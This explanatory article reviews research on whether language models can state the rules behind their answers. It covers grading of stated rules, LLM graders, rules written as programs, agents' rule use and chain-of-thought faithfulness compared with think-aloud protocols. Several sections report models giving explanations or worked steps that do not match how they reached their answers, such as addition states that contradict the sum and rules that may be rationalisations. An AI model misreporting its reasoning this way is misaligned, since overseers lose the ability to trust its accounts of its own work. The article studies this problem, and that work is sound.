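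The written rules also led Beger and colleagues to run a new experiment, in which they replaced each digit in the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a symbol such as "?" or "&" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model. Across two runs, its accuracy was 77% and 81% with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. They conclude that the model had become too dependent on the usual format and may have been using numerical shortcuts. But rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would separate these explanations better, because it would keep the familiar format and disrupt only the numerical order.

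An unintended rule can still work for a sound reason. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touches a black area that connects to the edge of the grid. The researchers graded this as unintended because it relies on connections between neighbouring cells instead of on whether one thing contains another. But the outside of a closed shape is the region from which one can reach the edge of the grid without crossing the shape, so Gemini's rule is close to a definition of "outside".

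The unintended grade thus covers both rules that give wrong answers on new grids and rules that give the right answers in unfamiliar terms. Only the first kind is a problem for predicting what a model will do next. Beger and colleagues care about both because they want models whose explanations people can follow, and they stress that they don't regard unintended rules as incorrect. They also counted words and found that people more often mention things like shapes and lines in their rules, while models more often mention cells, rows and values. Some of that difference may come from what each group was looking at.

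### From written rules to numbers

People had to grade the written rules, although a computer can mark the grids. One member of the team graded each rule, another reviewed the grade, and the team discussed cases where they disagreed or were unsure. To check how much the results depended on the grader, four members independently graded the same 192 rules, taken equally from the three models and from people. On average, two graders gave the same grade 84.8% of the time.

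Raw agreement is flattering because two graders will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The chance agreement for one category is the share of rules that one grader puts there times the share that the other grader puts there, and p_e is the sum over all categories. If both graders call 65% of the rules intended, 20% unintended and 15% incorrect, then p_e is 0.65² + 0.20² + 0.15², or about 0.49. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

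The average kappa for the four graders was 0.70. Rearranging the formula gives

p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.848 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.49

Graders who assigned grades at random, in their usual proportions, would have agreed on about half of the rules. The real graders' agreement was 70% of the way from that level to perfect agreement. This is conventionally called "substantial", but it still leaves many borderline rules.

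Kappa can also mislead when nearly every item falls in one category. In *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026), which uses questions from Japan's national school tests, two people marking GPT-5's open mathematics answers agreed 70% of the time but had a kappa of 0. This would happen if one of them marked all ten answers correct and the other marked seven correct, because chance agreement would also be 70%. It is therefore best to report both kappa and the percentage of agreement.

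A high kappa means that graders are consistent, but they can still be wrong. The four graders belonged to the same team and worked from the same reference rules, so they could have shared a bias. Hiding who wrote each rule from them would also be hard, because some rules written by people begin with instructions such as pressing the copy button in the experiment's software.

Models' answers also vary from run to run. Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the items three times, in digits and without Python. The overall percentages barely changed between runs, but only about 55% of the items received the same rule grade all three times. o3 was consistently right or consistently wrong on 81% of the items, so its stated rules changed more often than its success did. Some of this instability may come from the grading. Even so, the study supports claims about how often a model states unintended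 rules, but not about how it solves a particular puzzle. For example, Claude once explained the middle-colour puzzle by counting colours, but it might have given a different explanation on another run.

### Language models as graders

Reading thousands of rules by hand is slow, and Beger and colleagues hope that AI systems will eventually do it. Other researchers already use language models to grade stated rules. In *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a test built on text games, models describe a hidden rule in their own words. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, compares each description with the true rule and scores it 0 if wrong, 1 if partly right and 2 if correct. Two people also graded 99 of the descriptions. Their agreement was 0.795 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that, on an ordered scale, penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. The model's agreement with the two people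 was 0.84 and 0.79, so it graded about as reliably as they did.

A three-point scale of this kind has no separate grade for a rule that fits every example but isn't the intended one. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a set of rule-guessing games, uses a scheme that is more useful here. A grader compares the set of things that fit the stated rule with the set that fit the true rule, and decides whether the sets are identical, one contains the other, they partly overlap, or they have nothing in common. For the labelled strings, everything that fits "the last item is a digit" also fits "contains a digit", so the researcher knows to test strings that fit only the wider rule.

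On other kinds of open answers, model graders usually agree with people somewhat less than people agree with each other. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), where experts judged machine-written literature surveys, the average kappa was 0.65 between the model and the experts and 0.70 between experts. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, the model's kappa was 0.64 with one reviewer and 0.69 with the other, compared with 0.82 between the two reviewers. Agreement also varies with the quality being graded. In *What Makes a Good Response* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026), GPT-5.4 rated answers from research interviews on eight qualities. Its agreement with people ranged from an alpha of 0.87, for whether an answer conveys why an experience mattered to the speaker, to 0.61 for clarity, on which people also agreed least. The average alpha was 0.74, and it fell to 0.71 and 0.67 with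 two reworded versions of the instructions.

Graders can err in either direction. The grader in *BLUEX v2* was too lenient, mostly because it accepted points that people had rejected. The grader in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which concerns questions about legislation, was too strict. It failed 15% of the answers that people accepted and passed only 3% of those that people rejected. A researcher estimating the share of unintended rules would get too low a figure from a lenient grader and too high a figure from a strict one, and would still need to grade some rules by hand to find out which kind they have.

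A more serious problem for studies like ConceptARC is that a grader's accuracy can depend on whether a person or a model wrote the text. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini was good enough to stand in for a human reviewer on solutions written by people, but not on those written by models. The study had few reviewers, but if the pattern holds more widely, using such a grader to compare people's rules with models' rules would bias the comparison.

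Agreement among several model graders is not reassuring either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models marking Thai bar exam essays had an average weighted kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for three human examiners. Most of the difference came from three essays on a point that the regulations did not settle. On the other twelve, the two groups were about equally consistent. The models may have agreed on the contested essays because they shared a habit, and we would need an outside standard to tell whether their marks were any better.

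Deciding whether a rule captures an intended concept is more like interpreting a text than checking an answer key. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had a model grade one-sentence interpretations of interviews with teachers. The grader's scores reflected broad differences between the models that wrote the interpretations, but often differed from human ratings on individual passages, especially where the speaker's meaning wasn't literal. The researchers recommend using such graders to screen out weak models, but not to replace human judgment. For written rules, this suggests having a model grade the clear cases and people grade the borderline ones.

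### Rules written as programs

Researchers can avoid graders by asking the model to write its rule as a computer program. *A2RBench* (2026) points out that comparing a worded rule with a set of examples takes a person or another fallible model, whereas anyone can run a program and look at the result.

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) used this method on five models from early 2026, much newer than the three in the ConceptARC study. They gave the models the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new puzzles of their own. Each model produced the output grid in one conversation and wrote a Python program for the rule in a separate one. For the public puzzles, the researchers ran each program on the original grids, about 250 stored grids, and 50 freshly generated ones, and counted it as correct only if it got every grid right.

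| Model | Public puzzles: grid | Public puzzles: program | New puzzles: grid | New puzzles: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 31% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 45% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 64% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 17% | 10% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 24% | 6% |

Four of the five models produced a correct grid more often than a correct program on the public puzzles, and all five did on the new ones. The models also rank differently on grids and programs. On the public puzzles, MiniMax beats Kimi on grids but trails it on programs. Poor coding explains little of these differences, because about 85% of the failed programs ran and returned a wrong grid. The public scores probably overstate the models' ability, since some of the models are known to have trained on these puzzles.

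The comparison is not quite even, because a program has to be right hundreds of times and a grid only once. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that can matter, using 1,600 new puzzles on the ConceptARC concepts with ten test grids each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. Scoring more grids per puzzle therefore reveals many failures that a single grid would miss, but it can't show whether the model had the wrong rule or made a mistake applying the right one. A program tests the rule alone, because the computer applies it without error.

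Programs have limits too. Whether a program is right depends on which grids the researchers regard as fair. When they tested the same programs on grids from a generator that stretched the puzzles further, in ways no solver could have inferred from the examples, the success rate dropped to about 3%. Running a program also can't show whether it uses the intended concept or an odd rule that produces the same outputs. Gemini's rule about black areas connected to the edge passes if it gives the right output on every generated grid. A program shows a rule's outputs more exactly than the wording does, but the wording shows which concept the solver used to describe the pattern.

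### Does the stated rule describe the reasoning?

All of this concerns the rules that models state. Beger and colleagues also treat those rules as reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning, because the stated rule fitted the model's own grid in over 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the grid was correct.

To check the fit, a team member looked at each rule and grid together and judged whether the rule accurately described the grid. The team discussed ambiguous cases and left out unclear rules and badly formatted grids. With digits, the rule fitted the grid in 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. With pictures, the figures were between 93.6% and 97.4%, but these are harder to interpret because the researchers attributed errors in 49% to 77% of the picture answers at least partly to misreading the image. Their definition of such errors includes grids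 that conflict with the stated rule, so they seem to have counted some mismatches as fitting when they thought the model had misread the image. For either format, a stricter check would be to have someone apply the rule to the test grid before seeing the model's answer, then compare the two grids.

Suppose that the match rates are accurate. How strongly they support the inference depends on how often rule and grid would match if the model had reached the grid some other way. Let A be the hypothesis that the model used its stated rule, and B that it used a different one. Then

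P(A | match) / P(B | match) = [P(match | A) / P(match | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

A match favours A only if it is less likely under B. In the middle-colour puzzle, it is about equally likely under both. A model that took the middle colour and then wrote a rule about rare colours would show a perfect match, because both rules give the same grid. The ratio in square brackets is therefore about 1, and the match is almost no evidence for A. The same is true of any correct grid on which the intended and unintended rules agree, and the claim that o3's correct answers often rest on unintended rules is based on exactly these cases.

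Wrong grids are better evidence than right ones that the stated rule and the grid are connected. A grid can be wrong in countless ways, so if a strange rule predicts exactly the strange grid the model produced, the match is unlikely to be luck. The published match rates don't separate right grids from wrong ones, but we can calculate a minimum rate for o3's wrong grids. With digits, o3 had about 117 wrong grids and only about nine mismatches in total. Even if every mismatch involved a wrong grid, the stated rule fitted roughly 92% of the wrong grids, which is good evidence of a connection.

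The rule and the grid could still be connected even if the rule did not produce the grid. The rule comes before the grid in the answer, so the model could have derived the grid from the rule it had just written. But these are reasoning models, and they may have settled on both during the chain of thought. A model might try several pieces of Python code until one reproduces the examples, keep the grid that the code returns, and then describe the result in a sentence. Or it might guess a plausible grid and look for a rule that yields it. In either case, the rule and the grid would match because they come from the same earlier work, and the written rule could be an accurate summary, a simplification or a rationalisation.

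So the stated rule usually describes the solution the model submitted. It is much weaker evidence that the model found its solution by that rule or would apply the same rule to another grid. For the middle-colour puzzle, a researcher could test this by giving Claude a row in which the middle colour does not have the second-lowest digit among the rarest colours, and seeing which colour it returns.

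## Do models follow the rules they state, and state the rules they follow?

A model may label inputs correctly without being able to state the rule it follows, or it may state the correct rule but follow a different one. To demonstrate the first failure, researchers must establish which rule the model follows. Demonstrating the second requires examining how the model reached its answer, because a wrong answer may come from a mistake in applying the stated rule.

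### Labelling strings without naming the rule

Sherburn and colleagues trained a model to follow a rule so that they would know which rule it was using. Their dataset, ArticulateRules, has 29 types of rule for labelling strings. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, labelled more than 90% of new strings correctly for only five of them. Rewording the prompt and giving up to 128 examples made little difference. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model, or trained it further on a narrow set of examples. After 300 solved puzzles, it passed 90% on 20 of the 29 rule types. They kept ten on which it made no errors and fine-tuned it on another 500 puzzles with altered strings. It then labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for all ten.

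When Sherburn and colleagues asked this model to write down the rule, it got none right in 200 puzzles. It did slightly better at choosing between two descriptions, scoring above chance on five of the ten rules according to the paper's summary, but six according to the body. Fine-tuning on correct descriptions raised this to nine, even though they tested each rule on a version of the model that had not seen descriptions of it. Similar training barely helped the model write rules. It still got none right for seven of the ten rules, and was right more than 15% of the time for only one.

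It is less certain that GPT-3 was following the intended rules. The researchers checked by leaving one kind of alteration out of the fine-tuning and then testing the model on it. Accuracy stayed above 90% for only three of the ten rules when they left out strings with Markdown styling (asterisks and similar marks that format text), for six when they left out strings with extra spaces, and for all ten when they left out strings with an inserted instruction. So for most of the rules, the model had probably learned something that matched the intended rule on familiar alterations but not on every new kind. The grading allowed for this by also accepting a different rule if it described the model's labels on a wide range of inputs, but the model didn't produce one of those either.

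GPT-4 did much better without any fine-tuning. It scored 72% for written rules, compared with 7% for GPT-3 and 1% for Curie, a smaller related model, each on the three rules that it labelled best. Sherburn and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the fact that GPT-4, unlike the other models, was trained to follow instructions.

All of these models are several generations old, but some newer small models also have trouble stating simple rules. Barman and colleagues used 190 school problems that need only addition or subtraction, and asked for either the number or a formula with letters in place of the quantities. Qwen3 8B, from 2025, gave the right number 25 percentage points more often than the right formula. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 31 points. Five worked examples narrowed the gaps to 15 and 25 points, respectively. The formula had to match the reference exactly, so some of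 the gap may come from equivalent formulas that the researchers counted as wrong.

### When only one rule fits the examples

MIRAGE, a 2025 test by Jiachun Li and colleagues, asked models for the general rule behind a set of examples and, separately, for the answer to a new example. Models often got the new example right but failed to give the rule. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) object that such tests don't check whether the examples fit only one rule. If the examples also fit an unintended rule, a model that states that rule hasn't made a mistake.

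Their own experiment removes most of this ambiguity. Each input has seven or eight attributes, and each attribute is low, medium or high. A hidden concept depends on at most three or four of them. It might require attribute 1 to be at least medium and attribute 5 to be at most medium. Some concepts require every condition to hold, others at least one, and others a minimum number. The models were told which kind to look for and saw 100 or 200 labelled inputs. The researchers checked every possible concept of that kind by computer. Only one fit the examples in 47 of 48 cases with 100 examples, and in all 48 with 200. The models had been told to look within this family of concepts, though a quus-like rule outside it could also fit the examples.

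Four open models from 2024 and early 2025 (Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B) labelled new inputs and stated the concept. The researchers then applied each stated concept to the same inputs. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the concept requires | Model's own labels | Labels from its stated concept |
|---|---|---|
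| Every condition | 72–83% | 52–63% |
| At least one condition | 69–80% | 50–51% |
| A minimum number of conditions | 67–73% | 51–53% |

The stated concepts did badly because they included nearly all the attributes as relevant, between 6.6 and 7.5 on average. This is especially damaging when meeting any one condition makes an input True. Even if each of seven conditions allows only one of the three levels, a random input fails all seven with probability (2/3)⁷, or about 6%. Such a concept labels almost everything True, so it gets about half of a balanced test right.

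If a stated concept described how the model was labelling, it would give the same labels as the model, including the wrong ones. Qwen2.5 correctly labelled 84 inputs for which its stated concept gives the wrong label, and mislabelled 18 for which the concept gives the right one. The model therefore contradicted its stated concept on these 102 inputs.

The experiment shows that the models stated the wrong concepts, but not how they chose their labels. They weren't necessarily using the correct concept and failing to express it, since they mislabelled between a sixth and a third of the inputs, and their accuracy rose substantially when the researchers told them the concept. They may instead have labelled each new input by its resemblance to the examples, which could give a decent score even if they had no concept to state.

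Liu, Wan and Liu also gave the models hints. Naming the relevant attributes raised the share of fully correct concepts from almost nothing to between 19% and 84% when every condition had to hold, but it didn't help with the other kinds of concept. Naming both the attributes and their permitted levels brought the share to at least 81% for concepts that require all the conditions or at least one of them, where such a hint is the whole answer. When they added one wrong level for each attribute to the hint, success fell in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and concept type, and in the twelfth it was already zero. The labelled examples ruled out the wrong levels, so the models seem to have copied the hint without checking it against the examples.

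Finally, they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to state concepts. It went from stating 0% of concepts correctly to 96%, but its labelling accuracy fell from 64% to 50%, which is chance. When they trained it on both tasks together, it stated 97% of concepts and labelled 98% of inputs correctly, and it did about as well on kinds of concept that weren't in its training.

GPT-3's score of zero may also be partly due to fine-tuning. Sherburn and colleagues fine-tuned it only on labels before asking it for a rule, and training a model on one kind of answer can evidently ruin its ability to give another. However, GPT-3 wrote few correct rules even before the fine-tuning.

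### People who can't state the grammar

People can also learn a pattern that they can't describe. In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters can come after which. After he told them that the strings followed rules, they sorted new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones with accuracy well above chance, but they could say little about the rules. Psychologists still argue about what people learn in such experiments. One proposal is that they pick up common chunks of two or three letters instead of the grammar. If so, someone who says "it had a familiar pair of letters in it" is describing her own judgments quite well, even though she hasn't stated the grammar.

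*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Ma and Xu, 2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, later experiments of this type. In one of them, every sentence had two phrases, each made of a short marker word and a longer word, and each marker could go only with certain longer words. The models read 24 sentences, judged 96 more, then answered questions about the patterns they had noticed. GPT-4o accepted about 60% of the grammatical sentences and never accepted an ungrammatical one, even when the only error was a marker paired with the wrong word. When questioned afterwards, GPT-4o distinguished the two kinds of word in every run, but could not state in any run which words went together.

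GPT-4o seems to have followed a rule it didn't state, but the 24 sentences were still in the text, so it could have rejected wrong pairings because it found nothing like them there. The other model, o3-mini, rejected nearly every sentence. In many runs, it explained that it had looked for exact matches with the examples and treated anything else as wrong. This explanation accurately describes o3-mini's answers but is useless as an account of the grammar.

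A rule may also be hard to state because no short sentence expresses it. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses a task in which people learn what makes an object "wudsy" from sets of labelled shapes. The rule might be that the object is blue, that it is blue or small but not both, or that it is the only medium-sized object in its set. The researchers turned the shapes into text for language models and compared the results with those of Bayesian models, which build candidate rules from logical parts such as "and", "or" and "not" and weigh them by probability. The language models matched people's answers at least as well as the Bayesian models did, but made different predictions about which rules people were using.

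Loo and colleagues suggest that a neural network might learn something that works like "or" only for some inputs, or that depends on what the objects are. If such a model stated its rule as "blue or small", it would be giving an approximation, and an exact statement might be too long to be useful. Sherburn and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect a model to state its rule if a simple English sentence predicts its labels, but this is less reasonable if the sentence only summarises a messier process.

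A model's failure to state a rule doesn't show whether its answers follow no rule, a different rule from the one the researcher had in mind, or a rule the model can't put into words.

### Do better explanations go with better actions?

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) uses text games to measure how well players state a hidden rule and how well they act on it. The player reads accounts of earlier quests and then has to defeat a new guardian. In one game, the guardian's class determines the size of the weapon needed, and the guardian's role determines the colour. If the ranger class requires a colossal weapon and the berserker role requires a grey one, a player facing a ranger berserker has to buy a colossal grey weapon before going to the castle.

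A player could win by trying everything, so the score also depends on speed. If trying every possibility would take n attempts and the player wins on attempt t, then

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

With ten possibilities, winning on the first attempt scores 1, winning on the second scores 0.44, and winning on the tenth scores 0. The researchers multiplied the average efficiency of successful games by the share of games won.

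In a test of six models on eight games, models that stated the rule better also tended to act more efficiently. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.54 for the models and 0.85 for the seven human participants. For the models, it was 0.72 in games where the rule determined an item and 0.36 in games where the rule determined extra steps or their order. The weaker correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

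These correlations are weak evidence that a model uses the rule it states. They compare averages for each model and game, so they would also appear if some models were better at everything, or if some games were easier both to explain and to win. The human figure is higher, but it comes from very few people.

In some games, models acted fairly efficiently while stating almost nothing correct. Gemini 3.1 Flash did this most clearly. Such a model might be copying from the accounts it reads rather than following a rule it can't express. The researchers found signs of this when they varied the number of useful accounts that two other models could read. In most games, those models' scores rose as the accounts came closer to revealing the rule, as expected if the models were working it out. In one game, the scores instead followed the odds of winning by copying a weapon at random from the accounts.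 With few accounts, there were few weapons to copy, and the right one was often among them.

Zheng and colleagues also asked two models to name the right item or steps in a single answer, without playing. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy was 0.10 higher than its game score in the item games and 0.27 higher in the procedure games. The game score gives some credit for wins on later attempts, so on first attempts alone the gap would be at least as large. Qwen3.5 27B had a similar gap in the item games, but in the procedure games it scored higher by playing than by answering, perhaps because it could learn from failed attempts. Naming the right item isn't the same as stating the rule, but GPT-5.4 mini's results show that a model that can work out what to do may still not do it when the action takes several steps.

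### Knowing the rule and failing the task

The gap is much larger for agents, models that operate a computer or a robot. In *ICLWorld*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 160 tasks, each with three alternative rules. In one task, the agent rewrites customer notifications. One rule is to put the first letter in lower case and the rest in capitals, another is the reverse, and the third is to capitalise every word. The agent either reads the rule or watches a video of someone applying it.

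On 54 of the tasks with video rules, three of the agents also answered a multiple-choice question about the rule. They answered after watching the video and before acting, in a separate copy of the conversation, so the answer did not carry over into the task. In the computer cases, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, identified the rule 97.3% of the time but completed only 57.7% of the tasks. With a robot, it identified the rule 98.0% of the time and completed 19.6% of the tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller open model, answered every robot question correctly and completed 5.9% of the tasks.

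Few of the successes were due to luck. Without the rule, no agent in this part of the study completed more than 8.1% of the computer tasks or any of the robot tasks. Difficulty learning from video doesn't explain the failures, because on the full set of tasks, Astra completed 77.3% of computer tasks with videos and 75.5% with written rules.

But an agent can fail a task without breaking its rule. In most of the computer tasks, the rule governs one step of a longer job, and the agent has to finish the whole job to succeed. In one robot task, Astra had to load four blocks into a box in a given colour order. It answered the question correctly and picked up the right block first, but the block didn't settle into place, and Astra gave up after several attempts to grasp it again. It gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs. Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is carrying out the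 rule, which is convincing for the robot.

The computer tasks are harder to interpret. On the full set, Astra earned partial credit in 27% of its failed computer runs, usually because it got the step involving the rule right or handled some of the items correctly. In the other 73%, it may have broken the rule or never reached the point where the rule applied.

Comparing the three rules for the same task gives better evidence of whether an agent follows what it knows. On the 37 computer tasks in the subset, Astra succeeded on 18 under each of two rules and 28 under the third. It succeeded under all three on 14, which the researchers stress is low, though the maximum possible was 18. The difference between 18 and 28 is more informative, since the goal and starting point were the same each time. When labelling the difficulty of programming problems, agents followed rules based on the number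 of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether the problem's ID was odd or even. Checking an ID isn't hard, so the agents may have used a more natural rule instead.

They may also have failed to work out the odd-or-even rule from the video but recognised it in the list of options. For the same reason, Astra's 97.3% probably overstates how often it could have written the rule itself.

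### Getting the answer some other way

Barman and colleagues put the rule directly in the prompt, so that the model had nothing to discover. Some of their problems ask whether three points lie on a line. The rule is that they do if some number t satisfies

P₃ − P₁ = t(P₂ − P₁)

For the points (1, 1), (3, 2) and (7, 4), the differences from the first point are (2, 1) and (6, 3). The second difference is t = 3 times the first, so the answer is yes. A model that guesses will be right half the time, so the researchers asked for the working and counted an answer as verified only if it was correct and the derivation was sound.

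Llama 3.1 70B gave verified answers to 69.0% of 500 yes-or-no geometry problems, and OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did so for 17.6%. Qwen3 8B and 32B gave sound derivations for nearly all of their correct answers, but for the other models, a correct "yes" was poor evidence that the model had applied the given rule.

The result for addition is more striking because the models clearly know another way to add. The prompt described a procedure that adds the last digits of both numbers and any carry, writes down one digit of the answer, removes the last digits and repeats. For 68 + 57, the first step writes 5 and carries 1, leaving 6 and 5. The second step adds 6, 5 and 1, writes 2 and carries 1, which becomes the first digit of 125. The models had to write out every intermediate state and then the sum.

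With five-digit numbers, Qwen3 32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those came with a correct sequence of states. Some of the other 66 may contain harmless slips in copying or formatting. But if the written states lead to a different number, the model can't have got the correct sum by following them. It probably added the numbers using whatever method it learned in training and wrote the states alongside. With 35-digit numbers, Qwen's accuracy fell to 39%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 82% to zero.

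In another experiment, the models applied rules they had written themselves. They read a word problem, wrote a formula for it, and then used the formula on a second problem with the same structure. In one example, a woman collects 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The formula is (a − b − c) × d, and the second problem is about a laboratory that makes ceramic parts. Qwen3 32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It then reached the right answer for 181 of the 191, but for only 90 when the researchers made the numbers much larger. The formulas were as correct as before, so the extra failures most likely come from the arithmetic.

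A model can therefore follow a rule and still give the wrong answer, or give the right answer without following it. Suppose a model following the addition procedure for 68 + 57 takes 8 + 7 to be 14. It writes 4, carries 1, adds 6, 5 and 1 correctly, and answers 124. Another model writes a muddled series of states and then answers 125. Scoring only the answers favours the second model, even though only the first followed the rule.

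## Is a chain of thought a think-aloud protocol?

Qwen3 32B often added correctly while writing out the wrong steps. Still, because a chain of thought comes before the answer, it can look like a transcript of the model's thinking, similar to a recording of a person talking through a problem. Psychologists have studied such recordings for decades and found that the exact instructions given to the speaker matter a lot.

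Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* that what people say while working on a problem is evidence of the same kind as reaction times or eye movements. In their view, researchers needn't assume that it is accurate, but they need a theory of how people produce it. Many psychologists of the 1970s distrusted anything people said about how they solved a problem, yet accepted the same people's "yes" and "no" answers as data, a double standard to which Ericsson and Simon objected.

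### What people can report

According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, people can directly report only what they are paying attention to, which they hold in a short-term memory of perhaps four items. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head will at some point hold the 7, a carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and the result 765, and she could say any of these aloud. If she adds 3 and 4, she just remembers that the answer is 7, so she has no steps to report. With practice, longer procedures can become automatic in the same way.

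The theory distinguishes three levels of speech:

- Level 1: saying thoughts that are already in words, such as "carry the 3".
- Level 2: putting other thoughts into words, such as describing an image.
- Level 3: doing extra mental work to produce the report, such as picking out thoughts of a certain kind or finding a reason for each move.

Level 1 should leave the thinking unchanged and Level 2 should at most slow it down. Level 3 can change it, because the speaker has to attend to things she would otherwise have ignored.

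Real thinking aloud is hard to follow. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) give an example of what somebody might say while multiplying 24 by 36: "carry the 2," "fourteen," "one forty four," "let's see," and "seven twenty." With effort, we can work out that she multiplied 24 by 6 to get 144, then by 30 to get 720. If she had to explain her method to someone else, she would speak in full sentences and correct herself where she was unclear. Ericsson and Simon argue that she might also choose a more orderly method because it is easier to explain. Her explanation could then accurately describe what she did, even though she would have used a different method if she had worked silently.

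### Does talking change the thinking?

This problem is called reactivity. The experiments that Ericsson and Simon review mostly fit their predictions. In 1973, Karpf gave people a rule-learning task similar to the labelled strings. Each slide showed two letters that differed in features such as size, colour and border, and people had to learn which feature marked the correct letter. The 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many problems as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer.

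In 1962, Gagné and Smith asked people to state a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. These people found shorter solutions than people who gave no reasons, and afterwards did much better on a harder version. Wilder and Harvey later found the same benefit when people thought of reasons without saying them, which suggests that looking for reasons helped rather than saying them aloud.

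*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best that combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero, whereas describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance. Both tended to take extra time.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. Their participants played the Game of 24, where players make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. With 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. The researchers assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to work as they liked. On the same problems, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the comparison group 53%, and the think-aloud group took about seven seconds longer on average. The difference in accuracy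 could be due to chance (p = 0.067), but with so few people in the comparison group, a small real drop is also possible. The same problems were hard for both groups, so thinking aloud probably didn't greatly change how people solved them.

### What the recordings add to the answers

In Wurgaft and colleagues' study, people solved 20% of the problems that require division and 59% of the others. Scores alone would have revealed this gap, but the recordings suggest a reason for it. Of the people who failed the division problems, 47% never tried dividing, at least not aloud. They may have been able to divide but never thought of it, in which case they would need different help than people with weak arithmetic.

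The researchers dropped almost a quarter of the recordings, mostly because they contained nothing relevant to the task, even though the software told people to talk more whenever they went quiet. A language model then turned each remaining transcript into a diagram of the steps the person had tried. Its diagrams differed from human coders' diagrams somewhat more than the coders' diagrams differed from each other, but it processed nearly 5,000 transcripts in under two hours, while people would have needed about 816 hours.

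Think-aloud data can also help choose between theories that fit the same answers. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used data from 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. For each person, a language model wrote small programs that might predict the choices, using either the choices alone or the choices and the transcript. The researchers compared the programs on ten choices that the language model hadn't seen, with a score that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. Programs based on both choices and transcript scored better for 59.7% of people.

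The best program also belonged to a different class for 69.4% of the people when the language model could read the transcripts. A common change was from programs that directly compare the values of the two gambles to programs that first combine each gamble's gains, losses and probabilities into one value. Some of these changes may be noise, because a second search based on the same choices could also have ended in a different class. Still, the improved predictions suggest that the transcripts contained information about how people chose, which is a good reason to want something similar for models.

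### How a model's text differs

Researchers can trust think-aloud reports because people seem to solve problems in much the same way whether or not they think aloud. This reason doesn't extend to a chain of thought, which is part of the computation that leads to the model's answer, so removing it can change the answer.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's accuracy with and without a chain of thought on eight multiple-choice tests. The chain of thought raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but lowered it from 71% to 66% on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text. If a person's accuracy changed this way, we would call it reactivity. The change looks more like the effect of asking people for reasons than the effect of asking them to think aloud.

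A better human comparison may be working on paper. Someone doing long multiplication relies on the carried digits she writes down, and she might get the wrong answer if we erased one. Her notes are evidence about her method because she uses them. But she can also do some of the work in her head or tidy up the page for a teacher, and models can do the equivalent of both.

Models do a good deal of work without writing it down. In the guide dog study, they weighed a rule's wording against its purpose and gave their verdict in a single token. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside five small open models for concepts that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after a chain of thought. Switching off these shared concepts made the answer less likely, so the model was using them, but some important ones never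 appeared in the written chain. Similarly, a person can add 3 and 4 without being able to say how, but a model can leave out much larger steps.

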